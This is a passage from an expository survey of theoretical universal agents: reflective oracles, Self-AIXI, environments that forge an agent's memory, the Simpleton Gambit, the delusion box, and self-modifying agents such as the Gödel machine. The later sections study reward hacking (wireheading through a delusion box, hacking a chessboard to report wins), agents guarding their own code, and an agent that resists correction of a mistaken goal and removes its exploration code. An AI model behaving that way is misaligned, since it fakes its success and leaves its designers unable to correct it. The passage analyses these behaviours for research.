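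Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, strengthen the definition of the oracle, so that for each machine and input it has a single cut-off $q$. It always answers 1 for thresholds below $q$ and 0 for thresholds above it, and it can randomise only at $q$. They then prove three main results about games:

- In any computable game, there are strategies that are best replies to one another and that machines with the oracle can compute.
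- In a computable, infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. Each player must know its own payoffs, see what the others do and have a prior that covers the whole class.
- Even if the players don't know the game, or that there are other players, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply tends to 1, provided they explore enough.

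The 2016 paper had stated the second result without a full proof and explained why the third needs exploration. In its example, one player of matching pennies repeats the pattern turn, turn, stop, and the other always turns. Each could win every round by switching strategy, but each has a prior that makes any departure from its routine look likely to end all future reward. Neither player switches, so neither learns that this belief is false, even though both have a grain of truth.

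A method called Thompson sampling avoids this trap. From time to time, the agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were real. It therefore sometimes tries actions that a cautious Bayesian agent never would, and learns what happens.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a reason to doubt that rational players could learn to predict one another in such games. A player randomises only if two actions have exactly equal value, and a tiny random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break the tie. The players would then stop randomising, and each could exploit an opponent it had learned to predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, so it leaves out almost all such changes. The oracle's free choices about machines that never halt can also adjust the players' beliefs until the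 values are exactly equal. This answers the objection within the theory, but it is hard to imagine a real player with such finely balanced beliefs.

### Self-AIXI

In these results, the agents still plan as AIXI does, by assuming that they will take the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its later actions instead. It has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, one of which might be its own. After history $h$, it chooses

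$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_{a}\, V_\xi^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

The value on the right assumes that the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards acts as its self-model $\zeta$ predicts. So the agent plans only one step ahead.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI, but they had to assume that its policy was among those it considered. Wyeth and colleagues prove that reflective oracles make it possible to meet this assumption. If policies and environments share one oracle, and the mixtures give some weight to every member of their classes, then some Self-AIXI policy belongs to its own policy class. That policy may choose randomly between actions of equal value.

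Self-AIXI may act badly even when its predictions about itself are true. Suppose two cycles remain, and it can either stay put for a reward of 1 per cycle or walk to a door for 0 and then open it for 5. If it thinks there is only a 20% chance that it would open the door once it got there, its expected reward is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ for walking and 2 for staying, so it stays. It would certainly have opened the door, but because it never goes there, its mistaken estimate is never corrected, and its prediction that it will stay put is true every time.

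A further assumption in the original argument ruled out failures of this kind, and Catt and colleagues conjectured that it holds except in exotic cases. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this conjecture by constructing, for any fixed number of planning steps, a computable environment and a universal machine for the prior such that the agent never settles on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though it has a grain of truth.

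### One hypothesis for agent and world

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. In Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis is a program for a whole universe that alternately produces the agent's actions and percepts. An action is therefore evidence about the world, as in joint AIXI, but the hypotheses also include universes that contain the agent.

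The agent in Taylor's game can still cooperate when it isn't sure that the other player is its duplicate. It earns 10 if the other player cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player always makes the same choice it does, and a 50% chance that the other player cooperates at random half the time. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$, so the agent expects to earn 7.5. If it defects, that probability falls to 0.25 and it expects to earn only $2.5 + 1 = 3.5$, so it cooperates.

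The universal prior favours such similarities. If an agent's program takes 100 bits to describe, describing a universe with two copies takes those 100 bits plus a short instruction to use them twice. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents takes about 200. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under any version of the universal prior, the agent's policy carries some information about its environment. The theorem does not settle the long-standing dispute in decision theory over whether an agent should cooperate on such evidence.

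To make the agent's predictions consistent, the framework can use a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor is a mixture over machines, each of which can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions:

$$\rho = \sum_M w_M\,\lambda_M^\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the oracle, $w_M$ the weight of machine $M$, and $\lambda_M^\tau$ the probabilities $M$ produces when it can consult $\tau$. Asked whether $\rho$ gives the next bit a probability greater than $p$, the oracle must answer correctly unless the two are equal, in which case it can randomise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists for every universal prior whose weights a program can approximate from below, and that with probability 1 the predictions of $\rho$ converge to the truth in every universe in the class. The two devices have different costs:

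| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| What a query is about | the output of any machine | the next bit predicted by the mixture |
| Probability that a machine never halts | the oracle divides it freely between 0 and 1 | the mixture leaves it out |
| Priors | agents can have different ones | all agents share one |
| Queries per output bit | no limit | each machine sets a limit before it starts asking |
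| Planning | unlimited horizon | approximate, over finitely many steps |

With either device, a universe made up of these agents and a suitable environment is on the agents' own list. With a reflective oracle, agents that plan without a horizon eventually approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Agents that use the inductor do too, if they plan further ahead and more accurately over time. "Subjective" means that each agent does nearly the best it can by its own beliefs. Those beliefs become accurate about what actually happens but can still be wrong about what would have followed from actions nobody took.

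### Which oracle, and whose program

No physical computer can run any of these agents exactly. The search for an oracle eventually gets each answer nearly right, but nobody can say when that will happen, so a machine with a deadline may have to act on an early answer that is badly wrong. Wyeth and Hutter regard unlimited computation as the serious limitation of reflective AIXI. If an agent can already compute whatever it needs, it is unclear what it would gain from a faster processor or a better program, so the theory explains little about why it would improve itself.

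The agents also have to use the same oracle. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each wants to keep to the same side as the other. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are equally consistent predictions. If one driver consults an oracle that predicts the first and the other consults an oracle that predicts the second, they collide, even though each oracle is consistent. The theorems rule this out by assuming that everyone shares one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for separate players, though they think it is more reasonable for one agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture. It is also unknown whether the universal prior determines a single reflective universal inductor.

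Self-prediction could help with the lever that wiped AIXI's program. Self-AIXI could predict that it would never turn the motor again after pulling the lever, and so value pulling it at 3 instead of 12. But it would need a self-model that already gave this prediction enough weight, and it could not safely learn one by pulling the lever.

The theorems about how agents behave don't cover what happens if the agent pulls the lever anyway, because they assume that every action comes from the policy the agent started with. The inductor's predictions still converge, even in a universe where a magnet replaces the agent's program halfway through, since that universe is another program on the list.

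## When the environment can rewrite the agent's memory

Suppose the magnet leaves C's program alone and reaches only the cells where the agent keeps its record of past actions and readings. AIXI and the agents built on reflective oracles consult such a record, the history $h$, before every action, and take it to be correct. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, drop that assumption. In their model, the environment's output at time $t$ is the agent's entire memory at time $t+1$:

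$$m_{t+1} = o_t$$

An ordinary environment returns the old memory with the latest action and observation added. Other environments may shorten that memory, change it or replace it with an invented past. The agent has no other memory, so it cannot keep a private copy.

### True and counterfeit histories

Orseau and Ring call a history true if it has one action and one observation for every cycle so far, and if each memory began with the entire previous memory. Any other history is counterfeit. A true history can still contain false readings. If someone painted over C's sensor, a true history would record 0 every cycle, even while the lamp was lit.

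An agent with a deterministic policy can recognise some forgeries by working out what it would have done at each point in the record. The history is policy-consistent if every recorded action matches. Suppose C's policy is to stop the motor in the first cycle. In later cycles, it turns the motor after a reading of 0 and stops it after a reading of 1. Each entry below gives an action and the reading that followed it.

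| Record | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Policy-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | stop, 0 | turn, 1 | stop, 1 | yes |
| first reading changed | stop, 1 | turn, 1 | stop, 1 | no, C would have stopped in cycle 2 |
| last reading changed | stop, 0 | turn, 1 | stop, 0 | yes |
| cut short, last reading changed | stop, 0 | turn, 0 | | yes |

Orseau and Ring's first theorem is that an agent can prove in this way that some histories are counterfeit. A history that passes the test may still be counterfeit, as the last two rows show. The test also depends on the program staying the same, since an earlier program might have acted differently.

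### Cutting a record short and letting it regrow

An engineer can repeat the trick in the last row indefinitely by letting the record grow by $N$ cycles, cutting off the last $N/2$, changing the last remaining reading, and letting the record grow again. The history is always policy-consistent, because the agent chose every action in the record in response to the readings that now precede it. With $N = 4$, the engineer has tampered with the record 100 times after 400 cycles, and the record contains 200 cycles. Orseau and Ring prove that for any deterministic policy, the number of undetected changes can grow in proportion to time.

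The engineer also learns more about the agent than the agent can detect. In the table's example, the engineer sees how C responds to a 1 in cycle 2 and then to a 0, but C remembers only the 0.

### What a trustworthy clock adds

If the agent has a clock that the engineer cannot touch, it will notice at cycle 400 that a history of 200 cycles is too short. Orseau and Ring call a history watch-consistent if its length agrees with the clock. The engineer must therefore forge a history of full length. To change the reading at cycle 10, the engineer must also write down what the agent would have done from cycle 11 onwards. The agent never received the forged reading, so the engineer has to predict its actions.

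How hard this is depends on what the agent wants. Orseau and Ring argue for three claims about agents with a clock, but prove none of them.

First, an environment can deceive a prediction-seeking agent forever. This agent earns 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. In a room where the lamp is always dark, or one where it is always lit, the agent soon predicts perfectly and settles into behaviour that an ordinary program can reproduce. Let $T$ be a time by which it has settled in both rooms. A third room keeps the lamp dark for $T$ cycles, then replaces the record with one in which the lamp was always lit, and keeps alternating between the dark and lit records every cycle. The program for this room needs only a finite list of the agent's early actions, because it can calculate the later ones. So such a room exists, and all its records pass both tests. The argument doesn't provide a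 way to find the list, which may be hard because the agent itself is uncomputable.

Orseau and Ring argue that a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI can be deceived in the same way, because in some environments it stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour. Making it explore more might not help, because it must still spend a growing fraction of its time collecting rewards. The argument still applies if the engineer can tell in which cycles the agent is doing so.

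The third claim is that no environment can deceive a knowledge-seeking agent more than finitely many times. This agent prefers the observations it considered least likely, since they rule out the most hypotheses. Suppose a program could keep predicting its actions. Then the agent's list would include an environment that matches the real one as long as the agent acts as predicted, and responds differently otherwise. Since the agent would always act as predicted, it would never tell the two apart. But Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proved that this agent explores its world in an asymptotically optimal way, which seems to rule that out. If no program can keep predicting the agent, the engineer cannot keep forging its past.

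Orseau and Ring point out that the argument about forgery has a gap, because the engineer might not need to predict anything if some mechanical change, such as swapping 0s and 1s throughout, turned one consistent history into another. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but nobody has ruled out every other such change. Orseau's proof also covers only deterministic environments in which nobody alters the agent's record. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau said that the agent may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau and colleagues, 2013) describes a successor that does not make this mistake, but the argument about forgery would have to be made again for it.

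### Protecting part of the memory

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* suggests giving the agent a small memory that the environment can neither read nor change. This memory would hold the key for an authentication code, a short string computed from the key and the main record. Without the key, an engineer cannot produce the right code for a forged record. The agent would then have a reason to guard the protected memory.

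A key alone does not stop the engineer from restoring last week's record with last week's code, which is still valid. The protected memory must also hold something that changes with every entry, such as a count. Computer scientists have studied this problem as memory checking since 1991. A user with a little trusted storage keeps a large memory on an unreliable server, and each read returns either the correct value or a warning. Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa (2025) prove a general lower bound on the overhead this requires in *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead*.

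Such methods need an environment that lets the agent write to its memory, as Orseau and Ring point out about encryption. In many of their environments, the agent's actions and observations go into the record unchanged, and the agent cannot add a code.

### Why an agent may need to flip a coin

AIXI never needs to randomise. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) notes that the same is true of any agent that acts alone and forgets nothing. Orseau and Ring prove that an agent may need to randomise when the environment controls its memory.

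Suppose a device in the room wipes C's record after every cycle and writes only the latest reward, 0 or 1, to it. C can turn the motor or stop it.

1. In cycle 1, it ignores the action and writes 0.
2. In cycle 2, it stores the action in a place C cannot read, and writes 0 again.
3. In every later cycle, it compares the new action with the stored one. If they are the same, C earns 0 and the device writes 0. If they differ, C earns 1 and the device writes 1.

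A deterministic agent's action depends only on its memory. Suppose the agent turns the motor in cycle 2, when its memory is 0. In cycle 3 its memory is 0 again, so it turns the motor again and earns 0. The same happens in every later cycle. An agent that stops the motor when its memory is 0 fails in the same way. Every deterministic agent therefore averages 0, however much it can compute. An agent that chooses its action by flipping a fair coin in every cycle differs from the stored action half the time, so it averages ½.

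For a set $A$ of equally likely actions, Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average reward as $1/|A|$, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* repeats the figure. But in the construction as printed, the agent earns 1 whenever its action differs from the stored one, so the average is $1 - 1/|A|$. The theorem holds with either formula, but the formulas agree only when there are two actions. With three, the average is ⅔ rather than ⅓.

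Some policies do better than a fair coin here. Suppose the agent turns the motor with probability 0.9 when its memory is 0, and always stops it when its memory is 1. The device will probably store "turn". Eventually the agent stops the motor by chance and earns 1, and from then on its memory makes it keep stopping. Its long-run average is about 0.95. Making these random stops rarer brings the average closer to 1, but an agent that never makes them gets 0.

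Game theorists call an agent absentminded if it cannot tell whether it has been in the same situation before. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, give an example with no hidden device. An agent that continues twice and then exits earns 10, one that continues three times earns 1, and one that exits earlier earns nothing. If the agent cannot count, it must use the same probability $p$ of continuing each time, and its expected reward is

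$$p^3 + 10p^2(1-p)$$

Always continuing gives 1 and always exiting gives 0. The best choice is $p = \tfrac{20}{27}$, about 0.74, which gives about 1.83. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) has a similar example and credits the general observation to a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, which Orseau and Ring also cite.

With a clock, neither example requires chance. The agent could earn 10 by exiting at the third step, and C could turn the motor in cycle 2 and stop it from then on. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) explains that a player who knows how many actions have been played cannot be absentminded. Each combination of memory and time then occurs at most once, so the expected reward in a given environment is linear in each probability, and some way of setting every probability to 0 or 1 does at least as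 well as any values in between.

Randomising also weakens the agent's defence against forgery. If C flips a coin in every cycle, every sequence of actions is equally plausible, and the engineer can invent any past without having to predict what the agent would have done. Orseau and Ring leave open how a random agent could check its history.

### Which world produced this memory?

An agent that knows its memory $m$ may be false can treat $m$ as evidence about which environment it is in, rather than as a record of its past. It also doesn't know how many cycles have passed. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) builds an approach to physics on a similar question, asking what an agent should expect to experience next rather than what the world is like.

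Orseau and Ring begin with environments that ignore the agent's actions. Each deterministic environment $q$ has a prior weight $w_q$, which can come from the universal prior. They define the probability of the memory as

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m}\gamma_t$$

Here $q_t$ is the memory that $q$ produces at time $t$, $\gamma_t$ is a discount that gives later times less weight, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the discounts. The inner sum runs over every time at which $q$ produces $m$. The agent divides $q$'s term by the total to find how likely it is to be in $q$.

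Suppose there are two equally weighted rooms, and the agent's memory is 1011. The constant room produces 1011 in every cycle, and the other produces it only in cycle 3. With the discount $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, the constant room scores 1 and the other scores ⅛, so the odds are 8 to 1 for the constant room. With $\gamma_t = 0.9^t$, they are about 12 to 1. The agent has the same information in both cases, and only the discount differs. Some discount is necessary, because equal weights for infinitely many cycles would not have a finite sum, but the agent's situation doesn't determine which one to use.

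One could instead ask only whether a room ever produces the memory, in which case no discount would be needed and the odds would be even. Orseau and Ring mention counting only the first appearance, but doubt that it reflects the memory's real probability. Philosophers disagree over the same choice in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. "Thirders" count awakenings and give heads a probability of ⅓, while "halvers" give it ½.

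Actions make the calculation harder. To know how likely a room was to produce its present memory, the agent has to know what it did earlier. That depends on what it remembered then and what it expected to follow, including the present, so the calculation never ends. Orseau and Ring escape the regress by treating all action sequences of the same length as equally likely:

$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \sum_t \frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{\text{number of sequences } a_{1:t} \text{ that lead } q \text{ to } m}{|A|^t}$$

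Suppose C's memory holds ten 1s. One room writes a 1 whenever C turns the motor and a 0 whenever it doesn't. Another writes a 1 in every cycle, whatever C does. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions, only one produces this memory in the first room, but all of them produce it in the second. If the rooms have equal prior weights, the formula makes the second 1,024 times as probable as the first. Yet if C's policy is to turn the motor every time, both rooms were certain to produce ten 1s. The formula leaves out C's policy, which is the one thing C may know about its past.

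Orseau and Ring concede that there may be no canonical way to assign these probabilities. An agent might avoid the problem by choosing its whole policy before the first cycle, when its memory is still empty and it needs only the prior weights. Results from Tewolde and colleagues in 2023 support this approach. The researchers pair counting visits with causal decision theory, under which the agent's other actions stay fixed. They pair counting worlds with evidential decision theory, under which the agent would make the same change whenever it was in the same situation. Under either pairing, the agent never has a reason to depart from the best policy chosen in advance. However, finding that policy is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in every case.

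*Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief* (Schwarz, 2025) questions whether an agent should rely on its present evidence alone. In one case, a treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest. You see inside the red one on Monday and the green one on Tuesday, but if you see the treasure, someone replaces that memory overnight with a memory of an empty chest. On Wednesday you remember two empty chests wherever the treasure is. Schwarz thinks you should give each chest a probability of ⅓. Counting the worlds that could have produced your memory gives the same answer.

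The two approaches differ when someone makes a copy of you. Suppose you build an exact duplicate of your brain and activate it on Friday. You and the duplicate then have the same apparent memories, so a rule that looks only at present memory might put the chance that you are the original at ½. Schwarz argues that you should stay confident that you are the original, because you knew on Monday that this would happen and have learned nothing unexpected since. If you do change your mind, you might pay \$0.90 on Monday for a ticket worth \$1 if you ever went to school, then sell it back on Saturday for \$0.60 and lose \$0.30.

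The duplicate will be just as confident but will be wrong. Schwarz's advice also requires Monday's belief to survive until Friday, so Machine C could follow it only if it kept that belief in cells the magnet cannot reach.

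## When the agent can rewrite its own program

An agent that can write to its own tape can change its program without an engineer or a stray magnet. Suppose a larger version of machine C runs an agent that maximises reward, with a discount factor of 0.9, and expects to earn 0.6 per cycle by its own efforts. Someone offers it a reward of 1 in every cycle from now on if it first replaces its program with one that does nothing. The discounts $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots$ add up to 10, so keeping the program is worth 6 and accepting the offer is worth 10, and the agent therefore erases itself.

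### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring (2011) call this kind of offer the Simpleton Gambit in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. In their model, the environment can read the agent's program but not change it, so the agent becomes a simpleton only if it chooses to. Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* describes the gambit as a Faustian deal in which the agent gets the highest possible utility in return for taking the same default action forever.

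Orseau and Ring use the gambit to compare four agents modelled on AIXI. What each agent gets utility for implies which offer would tempt it:

| Agent | What it gets utility for | An offer it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| reward-seeking | each reward, from 0 to 1 | a reward of 1 in every later cycle |
| goal-seeking | reaching its goal once, worth half as much for each cycle of delay | the observations that count as reaching the goal, sooner than it could get them itself |
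| prediction-seeking | each observation it predicts correctly | the same observation in every later cycle |
| knowledge-seeking | observations that rule out hypotheses about its environment | more information than it could find by acting |

The first three agents can fully achieve their goals without making another choice, so they should accept once they are confident that the offer is genuine. The knowledge-seeking agent has less reason to accept. A simpleton cannot run experiments, so it learns only what the environment would show it anyway, and it would learn nothing from an environment that gives the same pleasant observation forever.

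An agent can also misjudge the offer. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* points out that an agent who accepts by mistake gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

### The delusion box

The gambit needs someone to make the offer. In a second paper, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the agent supply its own bribe. They place a programmable filter, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the environment. In each cycle, the agent's action has two parts, a program $d_t$ for the box and an ordinary action $a_t^e$. If the environment behind the box produces the observation $o_t^e$, the agent receives

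$$o_t = d_t(o_t^e)$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. For machine C, the box would sit between the sensor and cell 4, and C could program it to signal that the lamp was lit whether or not it was.

The reward-seeking agent's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Suppose it thinks there is a probability $p$ that such a box exists, and that it earns $\bar r$ per cycle on average if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per cycle. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent therefore starts to use the box, at the latest, when

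$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, this happens once the agent is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence to choose the box. If it would take 10 cycles to reach its goal by working and 4 to make the box display a false success, working is worth $2^{-10}$ and the false success $2^{-4}$. The box is then the better choice if the probability that it will work is more than 1 in 64. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show something predictable, because the real environment might surprise it.

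Ring and Orseau compare these agents to people who take drugs. The reward-seeking agent only needs to falsify its reward, so it can still see the rest of the world. The other two have to replace their observations with invented ones, so they can no longer see the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from the box because it already knows whatever it would tell the box to display. In his interview with MIRI, Orseau said that "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment", and that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that can't be faked this way. He says the agent would also see no value in entering a trap where every observation is the same. It could predict everything perfectly there, but it wants to learn and not merely to be right. The paper's argument covers only an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect that an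 agent that has to learn this would behave in much the same way.

Researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their own brains. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, objects that the comparison fits exactly only for the reward-seeking agent, because the other agents have no reward signal.

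### Agents whose code can die

An agent with a delusion box and an indestructible program is in no danger. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code in the environment, which can read and modify it. An infinitely fast device outside the environment runs whatever code is there. The agent is then mortal, in the sense that a change to its code can produce a program that no longer pursues the agent's utility.

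For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 in each cycle in which its code is still the original code, $c_0$, and otherwise gets 0. They then consider a special case in which the reward-seeking agent's code can be only one of two things, the original or a simpleton that makes the box report a reward of 0. As long as the original code is running, the best thing it can do is to make the box report 1. So in every cycle

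$$r_t = 1 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad c_{t-1} = c_0$$

This is the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also give the future the same weight, so they behave identically. The reward-seeking agent no longer pursues the task its designers set, and responds to the world only to protect its code.

Even an agent that aims to survive has only a limited interest in the world. Suppose the environment might delete the agent's program for one cycle whenever the agent turns its motor. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never turns the motor again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

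Ring and Orseau conclude that real reward-seeking agents could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They are extrapolating from the special case, which depends heavily on what the replacement program does. If the simpleton left the box reporting 1, the agent would lose nothing by becoming a simpleton and would have no reason to defend its code. The same agent accepts the Simpleton Gambit and fights off a magnet because it protects its reward, and protects its code only when the reward depends on that code.

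The other agents fit the description less well. To stay alive, the prediction-seeking agent must watch for threats, but anything it sees may prove a prediction wrong. The goal-seeking agent might look for somewhere safe before using the box, or eliminate whatever threatens it. The knowledge-seeking agent also avoids damage, which makes it more timid. But staying intact is not enough for it, because an intact agent can still fail to learn anything.

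### Three ways to value a change of goal

In all these cases the agent judges the future by the goal it started with. An agent that can rewrite its program might also rewrite its goal, and then it matters whether it judges the future by the old goal or the new one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models both kinds of change. Each action $a_t$ combines an ordinary action with a choice of the policy $\pi_{t+1}$, or of the utility function $u_{t+1}$, for the next cycle. An agent that changes its utility function also changes its policy, because it then pursues the new goal.

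Let $h$ be the history before cycle $t$ and $h'$ the history after it. The value $V(h)$ of following a policy is the value $Q$ of the action that the policy selects after $h$. Everitt and colleagues define three versions of $Q$:

$$\text{hedonistic:}\quad Q^{\text{he},\pi}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{t+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$\text{ignorant:}\quad Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\big]$$

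$$\text{realistic:}\quad Q_t^{\text{re}}(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\big]$$

The hedonistic agent judges each cycle by the goal it will have in that cycle. The ignorant agent judges every cycle by its present goal, $u_t$, but assumes that its present policy, $\pi$, will make all the later choices. The realistic agent also uses its present goal, but expects the policy it has just selected, $\pi_{t+1}$, to make the next choice.

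AIXI is ignorant in this sense, which is why it overvalued the lever that wiped its program. A realistic agent that knew what the lever did would not have pulled it.

### The chess player that can decide it has won

Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility is the reward, between 0 and 1, that it receives for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command instead of a move, and the command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

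Suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per cycle when it plays properly, and $\gamma = 0.9$. For simplicity, suppose it enters the command alongside an ordinary move, so it still earns 0.6 in the present cycle by the original goal. Afterwards every move satisfies the agent equally, so suppose it stops playing and earns 0 by the original goal from then on.

| Agent | Keeping the goal | Replacing the goal | What it does |
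|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | 6 | $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ | replaces it |
| ignorant | 6 | $0.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6$ | either |
| realistic | 6 | $0.6 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.6$ | keeps it |

The hedonistic agent values its future satisfaction, and Everitt and colleagues prove that its optimal choice is always to adopt a goal that any outcome satisfies. It may then care only about surviving to enjoy that satisfaction, or it may not mind being switched off. Heinisch describes a related agent that judges its whole life by the goal it has at the end, and this agent always accepts the Simpleton Gambit.

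The ignorant agent is indifferent between the options because it expects to go on playing chess either way. It will not seek out the command, but nothing stops it from entering the command by accident. The realistic agent sees that its successor would play badly, which is a loss according to its present goal.

Foresight also helps when the agent cannot prevent the change. A commenter on Heinisch's essay gives the example of an agent that chooses A or B twice. By its present goal, AA is worth 10, BB is worth 1, BA is worth 0 and AB is worth −1. Between the two choices, a program will swap the values of AA and AB. An ignorant agent picks A, expecting to pick A again, but its new goal makes it pick B. It ends up with AB, the worst outcome by its original goal. A realistic agent foresees that it will pick B the second time, so it picks B first and gets BB, which is worth 1 by its original goal.

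### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem of Everitt and colleagues is that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself. If $\pi_1$ is the policy it starts with and $\pi_t$ the policy it has by cycle $t$, then whatever it has observed,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_t(h_{<t})\big) = Q_1^{\text{re}}\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_1(h_{<t})\big)$$

The rewritten agent's action is exactly as good under the original goal as the one the original agent would have taken. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but not in a way that lowers the value of its actions. Hibbard proved in 2012 that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy under which it does not modify itself. The newer theorem covers every optimal policy, which matters more for safety because an agent might choose any of them.

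The proof goes one cycle at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and now considers a successor that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so choosing this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy. An optimal agent therefore doesn't choose it.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function. This requires the agent to foresee exactly what every available change would do to its later behaviour.
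- The original utility function does not depend on which changes the agent has made.
- The agent's beliefs about what it will observe don't depend on those changes either.

The last assumption excludes environments that react to the agent's program, such as the trader who read the robot's memory and paid only if it held a simple program. Everitt and colleagues also consider the first assumption too demanding and would like to replace it by having the agent learn what its changes do.

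The model lets the agent switch to almost any policy at any time. An action has to name the next policy, and a policy assigns an action to every possible history. By a diagonal argument, there are always more policies than names, so some policies have no name and the agent cannot switch to them. Everitt and colleagues show that this limit doesn't matter, since one can assume that an optimal policy has a name.

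The guarantee holds only for histories that the agent's own choices can produce, and it covers changes to the agent rather than to its observations. A realistic chess player would not change its goal but might hack the chessboard program to make it report wins, much as the reward-seeking agent used the delusion box.

A realistic agent also protects a bad goal as firmly as a good one. If its designers made a mistake in $u_1$, it has a reason to resist correction. If they meant the goal to change as the agent learned what people want, it would prefer to keep the goal fixed. Designers may also want the agent to explore by trying random actions now and then, but those usually lower expected utility, so the agent would remove the code that produces them.

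### The Gödel machine

Everitt and colleagues' agent simply knows what each rewrite would do. A real program has to find out, and the most demanding way to do so is by proof. In *Goedel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for improvements. While it deals with its environment, it also searches for proofs about its own code. It carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

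$$\mathbb{E}[\,u \mid \text{rewrite now}\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,u \mid \text{keep searching}\,]$$

The right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite that further search might find. A proof therefore shows that it is not worth waiting for a better one, which is why Schmidhuber calls the proven rewrite globally optimal. The rewrite is optimal only relative to what the machine can prove from its axioms, and the Löbian obstacle limits what the machine can prove about a successor.

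Orseau told MIRI that he thought the Gödel machine's design was very nice but not yet formal enough to show whether it works. The practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Orseau compared the machine with Levin search, which tries programs until one produces the required output. Trying a program is fast, but the Gödel machine has to search for a proof about each candidate. Very roughly, he said, this turns an exponential search into a doubly exponential one, and Levin search is already barely practical.

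Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that most changes to real AI systems cannot be formally proven to help. For example, whether a new tool for running tests improves a programming agent depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. A tool that helps in one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

A proof would not improve the goal. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would still use the delusion box, because doing so does raise its reward.

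### From proof to testing

The systems people have built replace the proof with a test. Each is an agent made of a large language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that supplies instructions, tools and a procedure for working through a task. The agent rewrites the scaffold and leaves the model unchanged.

Gödel Agent, introduced by Yin and colleagues in 2024, was the first agent of this kind inspired by the Gödel machine, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the agent's method as monkey patching, or replacing pieces of a program while it runs. Machine C did the same on a small scale when it copied cell 6 over its own second instruction.

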